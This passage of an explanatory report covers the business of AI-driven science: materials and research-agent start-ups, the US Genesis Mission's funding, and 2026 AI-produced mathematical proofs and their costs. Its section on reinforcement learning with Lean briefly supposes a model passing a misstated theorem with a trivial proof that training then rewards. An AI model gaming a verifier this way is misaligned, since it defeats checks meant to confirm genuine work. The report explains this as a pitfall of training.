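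Epstein, an entrepreneur in residence at the investment firm Cambridge Innovation Capital, sorts business models by how much of drug development an AI company takes on. A toolmaker earns a software margin, and a company that designs molecules for partners earns royalties. A company with its own laboratories and data can try to do without partners for as long as regulation allows. Isomorphic began by designing molecules for royalties and is moving toward the third model. Part of the $5 billion will go toward building up its capacity for clinical development.

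Alphabet's strengths matter less as Isomorphic takes a drug further through development. Phase III trials need hospitals, patients and years, and its partners Lilly and Novartis have run hundreds of them. Isomorphic can afford several with the money it has raised. It will have an advantage over its partners only if its molecules fail less often, and it can't find out whether they do until its first Phase II results, probably near the end of the decade.

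## Start-ups whose only business is scientific discovery

A few start-ups do only scientific discovery and have no chatbot, coding tool or search engine to earn money from. Their income is therefore a fairly direct test of whether discovery pays by itself. Alphabet, by contrast, can wait years for a drug from Isomorphic Labs because advertising covers its costs in the meantime.

Periodic Labs looks for new materials. Liam Fedus left OpenAI in March 2025 to found it with Ekin Dogus Cubuk. Fedus had helped create ChatGPT and led post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. Cubuk had led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind and co-written the paper on GNoME, a 2023 system that predicted large numbers of stable crystals. Periodic's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), reports that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a first funding round of $300 million,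 joined by Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, among others.

According to gentic.news' *Periodic Labs hits $7.5B valuation*, Periodic has since sought at least $500 million more, at almost six times its valuation eight months earlier. The lead investor is AMP, the new firm of Anjney Midha, who wrote *Investing in Periodic Labs* (2025) to explain Andreessen Horowitz's first investment in the company while he was a partner there. The higher valuation therefore comes from someone who already believed in the company. It is unclear whether the round closed, since Maini, a research editor at the investment firm Contrary, still listed only $300 million in funding in late September 2026.

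Lila Sciences, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, builds automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials. Flagship Pioneering, the venture firm that created Moderna, started it in 2023. The Pharma Letter's *Lila Sciences* (2025) puts the company's total funding at $550 million. The last round valued the company at more than $1.3 billion, and it is discussing another at a much higher valuation, according to Reuters' *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials*.

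Edison Scientific sells software agents that do research on a computer. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, spun the company out in 2025 to sell the agents it had developed. Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse in 2023 with money from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Rodriques runs Edison. The company says it has raised $70 million from Spark Capital, Triatomic Capital and others.

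### The loop between model and laboratory

Periodic and Lila both expect to gain an advantage from experimental data that nobody else has. Fedus explains why in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Published results in materials science are noisy, and two groups running the same experiment may reach different conclusions. Papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. They also almost never report failures, so a model trained on the literature learns almost entirely from successes.

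Suppose Periodic is looking for a material that conducts electricity without resistance above 200 kelvin (−73°C), a goal its founders have set, according to TBPN Digest's *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery* (2025). No known material does this at ordinary pressure. A language model reads the literature and uses physics simulations to predict which combinations of elements would form a stable crystal with the right properties. It then predicts a recipe, including the starting powders and the temperature. Robots mix, grind and heat the powders, and an X-ray machine measures the product. The model identifies what the sample contains, often a mixture of the intended crystal and several unwanted ones. Periodic adds the result to its training data whether or not the experiment worked, and the model uses it to propose the next experiment.

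The laboratory also changes how the model learns. Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between two answers, which Fedus says capture style and intent better than correctness. Periodic instead rewards the model based on experimental results, according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*. Experimental results are a slower kind of verifiable reward.

Collecting useful data was harder than installing robots. Fedus says a twenty-year-old simulation result is almost worthless if nobody knows what its author was testing. Periodic therefore tries to record the hypothesis, the procedure and the outcome together. It first asked scientists to wear GoPro cameras in the laboratory, which they disliked, and then switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

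The pace of experiments remains the main limit. According to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*, Radical AI, a New York competitor, can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day, or about 9,000 a year if the laboratory never stopped. Biology is slower still, and Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the loop there "still often anecdotal". Fedus chose materials partly because experiments are relatively quick and good simulators already exist.

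### Periodic's first model

In September 2026, Periodic released its first model, Neon, which interprets the X-ray measurements in the loop. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, which gives each material a pattern something like a fingerprint. Laboratory samples are usually impure, so several patterns overlap, and a specialist may need a long time to separate them.

Periodic assembled 134 such problems that experts find hard. Neon solved 55.3% of them at a little over $4 per problem attempted, according to 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 solved about 40% at a little over $7 per attempt, or roughly $18 per problem solved, against $8 for Neon. GPT-6 Astra cost about as much as Fable and also scored below Neon. Periodic says it used at most 1,300 of Nvidia's H200 chips for the final training, a tiny number by the standards of frontier developers.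 This comparison makes Periodic look more efficient than it was if it started from a model that someone else had trained, as its description of the process suggests.

These are Periodic's own results on its own test. Neon also led on 198 problems that Periodic prepared about chemical systems kept out of the training data, although the company concedes that this set is easier. The software around the model made a surprisingly large difference. Periodic's tools solved 3.8 times as many problems as a set-up based on Claude Code with standard X-ray tools, at about the same cost per problem. When both models used Periodic's tools, Neon solved only about 1.4 times as many problems as Fable. Good tools may therefore account for more of the performance than private data, and competitors can build tools without a laboratory.

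A company also can't tell whether its loop works unless it interprets X-ray patterns correctly. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had found no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. A loop that misidentifies its samples also trains the next model on the mistake. It was therefore sensible for Periodic to work on interpretation first, but Neon's scores don't show whether Periodic can find a useful material.

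Lila has published less. In March 2025 the New York Times reported that two of its scientists, working with its AI, had taken four months to find a new catalyst for making hydrogen from water. The catalyst does not need iridium, the scarce metal used in commercial catalysts. Geoffrey von Maltzahn, Lila's chief executive, told Reuters that the speed of a later trial impressed Amazon's staff, but neither company gave figures.

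### How often Kosmos is right

Kosmos, Edison's main research agent, is a better-documented test, although it has no robotic laboratory. A scientist gives it a data set and a broad aim. For up to 12 hours, many copies of the agent analyse the data and search the literature in parallel, recording their findings in a shared store that guides the next round. Kosmos then writes a report that links each statement to code or a paper. An average run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, according to Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, who introduced the system in *Kosmos* (2025).

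They asked independent scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports.

| Type of statement | Judged | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

A report thus contained about seven wrong statements on average. The interpretations, where any discovery would appear, were wrong most often, though 19 interpretations are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Scientists who collaborated on the work estimated that one long run did the equivalent of about six months of their own research. That estimate probably leaves out much of the time needed to find the errors.

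In a separate test, described in *When AI Does Science* (2025), Humza Nusrat and Omar Nusrat gave Kosmos three hypotheses in radiation biology. They checked whether the genes Kosmos singled out predicted the outcome better than genes picked at random. One hypothesis held up well and one failed. The third was that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. The set had some predictive power, but so did many random sets. This preprint is too small to show much about how often Kosmos is right, but its comparison with random genes is useful because Kosmos can give a plausible explanation for a result that random genes would match.

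Edison Scientific charged $200 a run when it launched Kosmos in November 2025, and said the price would probably rise. At $200, it would need 50,000 runs a year to earn $10 million, which is probably why it now also seeks company-wide contracts. It will install Kosmos across Pfizer's research and send scientists and engineers to work with Pfizer's teams. Incyte, an American drug maker, signed a similar agreement in May 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery*. Neither announcement gives a price.

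### Who pays, and who keeps the data

| Company | Money raised | Latest reported valuation | Examples of customers | What they pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | $300 million, with at least $500 million more sought | $7.5 billion | An unnamed chipmaker | Custom materials |
| Lila Sciences | $550 million | Above $1.3 billion | Amazon | Work in its automated laboratories |
| Edison Scientific | $70 million | Not announced | Pfizer, Incyte | Runs of Kosmos and company-wide use |

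Periodic plans to sell materials to the semiconductor, space and defence industries. McKay reports in *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* that its early work includes helping a chipmaker deal with heat. According to Maini, Periodic also plans to train a model to design a superconductor in-house, then sell a more general version to manufacturers whose researchers still run experiments by hand.

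Lila has the largest published contract of the three. On 1 December 2026 Amazon said it would spend up to $100 million on Lila's laboratories to work on data-centre cooling, low-carbon fuels, packaging coatings and flaws in quantum computers. Amazon will own the results. Reuters reports that Lila takes a share of revenue only when its own scientists lead a discovery, so it will probably earn just fees from this work. This rule avoids much of the dispute over credit that weakened OpenAI's royalty proposal, because both sides can usually agree more easily on who led a project than on how much a model contributed.

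Amazon's cloud business also plans to let drug, chemical and energy companies run Lila's technology in their own accounts from the second half of 2027. The Pharma Letter had already described Lila as a company that supplies a platform to partners and has no drug programmes of its own. Lila is therefore moving further towards selling software, as Edison has done from the start.

Contracts like Amazon's make it harder for these start-ups to turn experimental data into a private asset. Von Maltzahn says Lila's models improve as they train on more laboratory data, but Lila has promised not to share what it learns from Amazon with other customers. If that rules out training a common model on Amazon's results, Lila must pay for its own experiments to improve the service it sells to everyone else. Edison has the same problem. It promises Pfizer a "proprietary intelligence advantage", while Incyte's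 head of research hopes that his company's data will help train Kosmos. Kosmos can learn separately for each company, but then Edison gains little that it can use for the next customer. The Merck agreement limits Isomorphic in a similar way.

None of the three has published its revenue. XtalPi, an older Chinese company that combines AI drug design with robotic laboratories, is listed on the stock market, so its published results give some idea of what to expect. XtalPi (2026) reports revenue of 393.6 million yuan (about $55 million) for the first half of 2026, down from 517.1 million a year earlier, when it received a $51 million upfront payment for licensing a group of drug programmes. Sales of robotic laboratories and related services more than doubled to 193.5 million yuan, almost half the total. XtalPi still lost 224.9 million yuan. Discovery can bring it large payments, but they are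 irregular, while its sales of tools and services are growing quickly.

Much of the demand for new materials also comes from the AI industry. Bloomberg's *Bezos backs this AI startup to discover new materials for chipmaking* reports that CuspAI, a British start-up, began with carbon capture and water purification but now devotes 80% of its research to semiconductors because chip suppliers asked for help. Its value rose from $520 million to $2.6 billion in under a year. Periodic's chipmaker customer and Amazon's data centres are other examples of this demand. These customers are good first buyers because they have urgent problems and plenty of money, but they could spend less if investment in AI slows.

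### Why researchers left the large laboratories

Fedus studied physics and worked on a dark-matter detector before he turned to machine learning. He argues that nobody can build an AI scientist without doing real science, which he calls non-negotiable. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI considered investing in Periodic, but OpenAI is not on the law firm's list of investors. In 2025, a materials laboratory inside a large AI company would have had to compete for money and attention with chatbots and coding tools that already brought in revenue, even though the company could have paid for the robots and furnaces. Anthropic has since opened a wet lab.

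Investors also made it easier for researchers to leave companies such as Meta. Rishabh Agarwal, a founding member of Periodic, gave up a Meta pay package that he described as ten times a reported $1 million a year, according to Financial Express' *IITian rejects Meta’s million-dollar job offer to launch an Nvidia-backed startup*. He said he wanted a different kind of risk. But if the round valuing Periodic at $7.5 billion closed, an early employee's 0.5% stake would rise from $6.5 million to about $37 million, before dilution from the new shares. Researchers may leave because they believe in the science, but they may also know that investors will value the company highly before it has sold a material.

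The most informative departure is Kevin Weil's, because he ran OpenAI's science division. Inc. Russia reports that on 22 October 2026 he announced Warp Sciences, which had raised $215 million at a valuation of $865 million. Its chemists will wear cameras and sensor gloves while they work, and Warp will use the recordings to train robots to make and test compounds. Weil said he wanted to bring AI out of the browser and into laboratories. His departure suggests that he saw more room for this work outside OpenAI, but it does not show that OpenAI refused to do it.

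Warp will start by selling a service that drug companies already buy. Once chemists find a promising molecule, they make and test thousands of variants, and many American companies send this work to Chinese contractors such as WuXi AppTec. Warp can charge for each batch of compounds whether or not any of them becomes a medicine, so its early income will depend on whether it is faster or cheaper than those contractors. It has not yet published evidence that its robots are faster or cheaper.

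## The Genesis Mission and the US government as partner and customer

Start-ups such as Periodic Labs need someone to pay for research years before it produces anything to sell, as governments have traditionally done. Since November 2025 the US government has gathered much of its work on AI for science into a programme called the Genesis Mission, and most of the large American AI developers have joined. According to the figures published so far, though, the developers are mostly contributing to the programme rather than receiving from it.

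### The order and the budget

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the mission with the Manhattan Project and puts the Secretary of Energy in charge. The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, which operate some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Three of the laboratories also do research for the country's nuclear weapons. The order requires the department to build a secure platform that joins these computers with AI models, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Scientists and companies would use the platform to train models on the data and to have AI agents plan and run experiments.

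Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. He wants to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the $1 trillion the United States spends on research and development each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Economists have no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so it will be hard to tell whether he succeeds.

An executive order cannot create a budget, because only Congress can appropriate money. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI-for-science projects, largely at national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). In July 2026 it selected another 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). Gil said the department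 had received more than 5,000 proposals, so it selected roughly one in eighteen (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

Twelve larger projects followed in October, sharing $159 million (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" in the title is the administration's new name for AI. Seven universities, four national laboratories and one fusion company lead the projects, and no AI developer does.

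The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a much larger figure, the total of commitments from more than 15 agencies. Those commitments still depend on funding from Congress. For 2027 the administration asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. Senate appropriators instead proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In late November Congress had not passed a 2027 budget, and the laboratories were running on the previous year's funding under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

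At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in the Senate's figure for a whole year in about two and a half days, and developers would receive only part of that annual sum. Direct income from Genesis is therefore unlikely to be their main reason for joining.

### Memoranda, awards and pledges

Announcements about the mission mix several kinds of commitment, and only some of them involve money.

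| Arrangement | Announced | Amount | Who provides it, and to whom | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoranda with 24 organisations | December 2025 | None stated | Nobody | An intention to cooperate |
| First awards | December 2025 | $320 million | The department, largely to national laboratories | Awards |
| 278 selected projects | July 2026 | From a $293 million call | The department, to research teams | Selections the department could still cancel |
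| Twelve second-phase projects | October 2026 | $159 million | The department, to research teams | Awards |
| Pledges by 11 companies | October 2026 | $2.4 billion | The companies, to the mission's consortium | Promised credits and tools |

The first agreements under the Genesis Mission were memoranda of understanding, which usually commit neither side to pay or deliver anything. On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, along with chip makers and the start-ups Periodic Labs and Radical AI. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), its memorandum covers sharing information and coordinating work, and the parties may negotiate specific projects later. The department requires products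 made for the mission to be "architecture-agnostic", which should make it harder for one supplier to tie the laboratories to its own system.

The companies' pledges are large but less definite than they look. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. These are credits and tools rather than cash, and the White House did not explain how the companies calculated their value or when they would deliver them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. Partners had already promised more than $800 million in July, according to the Department of Energy (2026), but FedScoop put all industry commitments at $2.5 billion in November, so most of July's sum must be counted again in October's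 $2.4 billion.

Pledges like this cost developers little. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. If it valued its $150 million pledge at list prices, the credits would cost it about $22 million to provide, and less if researchers don't use them all.

The companies hope the gifts will lead to sales. In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, says that first comes an investment "and then the revenue will flow". For example, *Google commits USD $40 million to US Genesis Mission* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google's July offer covers one year of seats and tokens for tens of thousands of laboratory staff. Google Cloud (2026) had already described its government version of Gemini as a possible "AI backbone" for the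 department. After a year, staff who have built their work around Gemini will want to keep it, and the department will have to pay. Federal contracts can be large. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### What the laboratories offer

Even before they sell anything, developers get feedback from scientists they could not easily hire. OpenAI and the department brought together more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories to test OpenAI's models on problems from their own fields, judge the answers and give structured comments to guide later versions. Kevin Weil, who then ran OpenAI for Science, had already learned how useful such feedback could be from meeting Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore. In a talk OpenAI published, Weil recalls that Spears told him things he did not know about his own product.

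Spears also described testing an early reasoning model on shock waves in steel. When he asked how to solve the full three-dimensional problem, the model recommended Hydra, Livermore's own simulation code. Hydra had taken Spears three years to learn, and export controls keep it from the public, so the model could not run it. A developer working inside the laboratories can learn how to connect its models to such tools, and that experience would help it sell to any company with specialised software.

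OpenAI installed its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three weapons laboratories share. It also worked with Los Alamos to develop tests of how scientists can safely use AI in hands-on laboratory work.

Members of the Genesis Mission Consortium contribute computing, tokens or expertise in return for access to shared computers, data and facilities, according to the consultancy Everglade's *The Genesis Mission*. The consortium had about 70 members by November. Through membership, a developer that wants permits and electricity for data centres can also present itself as part of a national effort, and a company selling to cautious institutions can point to the weapons laboratories as users.

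The scientific results published so far are modest. OpenAI's best-documented example is still Spears's rough fusion estimate. The laboratories have also released Genesis Agent Skills, free software that gives AI coding tools specialist guidance, according to Black Engineer's *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*. Teams have cleaned up hundreds of datasets, work that Gil distinguishes from putting files online for download. The more striking figures are goals, such as one new project's aim to cut the time it takes to design specialised chips from months to minutes, reported in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

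### Who may keep what

The order requires the Secretary of Energy to vet users, apply uniform cybersecurity rules and enforce limits on classified, private and export-controlled information. The Secretary must also set policies on who owns and may sell what the mission produces, including inventions from experiments that an AI system directs. MeriTalk reports that teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets the right to use them. US law has let universities and small companies keep inventions from federally funded research on similar terms since 1980.

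Rules about models matter more to a frontier developer than rules about inventions. If a company improves its general model with laboratory data or scientists' corrections, it needs to know whether it can keep selling that model after the project ends. The order calls for data-use and model-sharing agreements but leaves their terms to the department. Private owners of valuable data, such as Merck and Amazon, have set stricter limits on what Isomorphic and Lila may do with their data.

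### OpenAI's requests to the White House

On the day OpenAI signed its memorandum, it also sent a ten-page submission to the White House science office. *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (Park, 2025), by OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy, sets out the company's proposals. Most would help scientists or workers, and most would also help OpenAI.

| Proposal | Direct beneficiaries | What OpenAI could gain |
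|---|---|---|
| A National Frontier AI Access Allocation, which would ration AI use like telescope time | Researchers at universities, national laboratories and non-profits | A public budget for using models like its own |
| Federal investment in, or contracts with, projects such as Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre plan | Federally funded researchers | A reliable buyer for computing capacity |
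| Federal data in machine-readable form | Anyone training models, including OpenAI's rivals | Training data it does not have to produce |
| Funding for the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing platform | Academic and non-profit researchers | Sales, if the platform buys access to its models |
| Small-business research grants that also cover adopting AI | Small companies | New customers, with public help |
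| Public training programmes with partners such as OpenAI Academy | Students and workers | People who learn AI on its products |

The access allocation is closest to OpenAI's existing business, because the government would support usage. Park does not explain how the government would choose the models or what it would pay. The scheme would mainly help scientists if they could spend their allocation on any model, including free ones they run themselves, but it would mainly help one or two companies if officials bought a block of access from them. The request for open data is the least self-serving, since smaller competitors would get the same files.

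Park supports the proposals with four examples of GPT-5 helping scientists. The most striking is a 79-fold gain in the efficiency of molecular cloning, in which biologists insert a piece of DNA into bacteria that then copy it. Park gives no baseline for the figure, which comes from experiments that OpenAI ran with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and published the same week. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method, and scientists carried them out. Efficiency here means the number of correct clones from a fixed amount of DNA, not speed.

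The difference would be small for many laboratories, because the bacteria still need a night to grow and someone who wants a single common piece of DNA usually gets enough clones anyway. A higher yield helps more when DNA is scarce or when researchers want a large collection of variants. Park also leaves out how often GPT-5 failed to help, which a government would need to know before paying for access on a national scale.

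The examples support giving scientists access to strong models but have little bearing on Stargate. Park argues for Stargate by citing US rivalry with China, which added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. He suggests that "a portion" of Stargate's computing might go to public researchers, so most of it would presumably still serve OpenAI's own business.

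### Neglected science or weak terms

The case for the mission follows from Nelson's argument that companies underfund research whose benefits they cannot keep. The second-phase projects include calculations about fundamental particles, the design of quantum magnets and an assistant for tuning a machine that separates rare isotopes, none of which a drug company or chatbot subscriber would pay for. But the list also includes Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has raised billions of dollars privately, so the selection does not consistently favour neglected fields.

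The mission consistently favours research that uses AI. Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January that the programme behind a grant he wanted to renew was ending. He then won a Genesis award because his laboratory was already developing AI to design genomes (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*). The administration has frozen or cancelled thousands of other grants. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Even if he is right, the mission will not help a scientist with a neglected question that does not need AI.

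Critics can also argue that the companies are giving something they can supply cheaply in exchange for access to federal data and experts they could not easily replace. *White House Orders AI for Science*, a newsletter article, describes private partners training models on proprietary federal datasets. IFP, a think tank, notes that earlier systems also relied on public data. AlphaFold was trained on publicly funded archives, and GNoME, the crystal-predicting system, used a database supported by the Department of Energy. IFP argues that the main obstacle to more models like AlphaFold is a lack of good data. Computing can be much cheaper. IFP estimates that training GenCast, a leading weather model, probably cost about $10,000, although the DNA model Evo 2 needed about $10 million of chip time.

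Training on data does not use it up, so if everyone can use a federal dataset, the public loses very little by letting OpenAI use it too, and a better model may help other scientists. The public gets a poor deal if consortium members receive data or expert feedback that outsiders cannot get, then sell the improved models back to the laboratories at full price. The Department of Energy has not published enough of its agreements to rule that out. It can still bargain for access to the improved models while several suppliers are competing for its laboratories, but it will have less leverage once the free credits run out and thousands of scientists depend on one company's tools.

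## Mathematics, where results are large and paying customers few

The Genesis Mission funds some calculations that no company would buy, and mathematics has even fewer buyers. Patents do not protect theorems, and mathematicians are a small market. OpenAI offers 100,000 mathematicians and other scientists free access to its best ChatGPT models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The best-known reward is the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of them, and then said it would not claim the prize. Its executives estimated that the work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

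### The claims of 2026 and who has checked them

That problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it does not. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up, reaching infinite speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force drives the fluid. Two of the four official versions of the problem allow such a force, so the proof would count, although Scientific American calls this the "often-ignored" part of the problem.

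On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each said that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Both companies claim to have an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly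 than n, which would refute the hypothesis but leave the P versus NP problem open.

Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his own could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Yet Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP that he expects immediate consequences for almost no one outside the field (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). This illustrates how important a result can be to science without anyone having a reason to pay for it.

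More claims followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers thin out. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Three days later both companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP.

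| Claim | Date | Machine check | Checks by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean proof | Mathematicians believe it, with less confidence than the Riemann proof |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results | OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 26 October | Lean proofs from both | Independent review under way |
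| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Lean proof, certified by outsiders | Outsiders confirmed the formal statement; nobody yet understands the whole argument |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | Depends on a numerical certificate unpublished in late November | No outside check reported |
| VP ≠ VNP (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 23 November | Lean proofs from both; Anthropic's passed three outside checkers | No public review |

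The Riemann proof has been checked most thoroughly. It is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop the language and its main library, certified both the statement and the proof within a day (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). The people who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis are helping to organise the review of its refutation. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but one that is still enough to refute the hypothesis (Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*). On 3 December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described the refutations as claims.

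A Lean proof guarantees that each step follows, but somebody must still confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) explains. Lean also cannot show that a result is new. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that one proof in the withdrawn October manuscripts had a sign error, and that more than half of the main results there still lack a formal version. No journal is publicly known to have finished refereeing any claim in the table.

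### What a theorem costs

OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, and 300 billion across all the problems they attempted. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, estimated that the larger number would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices. OpenAI's own cost was probably much lower. If it spent 15 cents per dollar of list price, roughly the ratio in Anthropic's accounts, the total was about $2.3 million. Even $15 million is less than seven hours of OpenAI's revenue at its 2025 rate. Training the model costs far more than these runs, but a frontier developer would train a stronger general model anyway, to sell for coding and other uses.

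The lowest cost estimates leave out failed attempts. OpenAI estimated that the tokens behind its ten August results, on problems from sphere packing to cryptography, would cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

The research organisation Epoch AI includes unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in its FrontierMath tests. The official run allowed $300 or 72 hours a problem. All attempts together, including failures, cost over $220,000 and reportedly produced five solutions, or about $44,000 per solution. That is more than 200 times OpenAI's August figure, although the problems and models were different.

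OpenAI disclosed in October that its model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that an average published result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). If each family of results answered one problem, about 9% of attempts led to published results. If failures took as long as successes, each family took about 32 hours of computing, including the failed attempts.

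### Why proofs are good training material

A developer can improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this method because its answers are right or wrong, which makes the reward verifiable, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* notes.

Take the statement that n² + n is even for every whole number n. In Lean, this says that for every n there is an m with n² + n = 2m. Suppose the model writes eight proofs. One checks the first hundred numbers and declares victory, and Lean rejects it. Another notes that n² + n = n(n + 1), and that one of two consecutive numbers must be even. Lean accepts that one. Say two of the eight pass. Each passing proof gets a reward R of 1 and each failure gets 0, so the average, R̄, is 0.25. A simple training rule then changes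 the model's weights in proportion to

(1/8) × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) × ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

Here p is the probability that the model writes a given attempt, and ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The two good proofs count +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each. This makes the model more likely to factorise first next time, without anyone having to read the proofs.

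Under this rule, the model learns nothing if all eight attempts fail, because every Rᵢ equals the average. Navier–Stokes would therefore have been useless for training an early model, and developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. Each problem must also be stated correctly. If someone leaves out the 2 and writes n² + n = m, the model can pass by setting m equal to n² + n, and training will reward a trivial proof.

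Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, its 2024 competition system, with rewards from Lean. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model instead wrote its proofs in ordinary prose and scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The mathematician Terence Tao had just argued that nobody could hire enough people to grade such proofs for training (The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*). OpenAI has not explained how it got around this problem, so formal proof may be only part of how such systems are trained.

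### Whether the skill carries over

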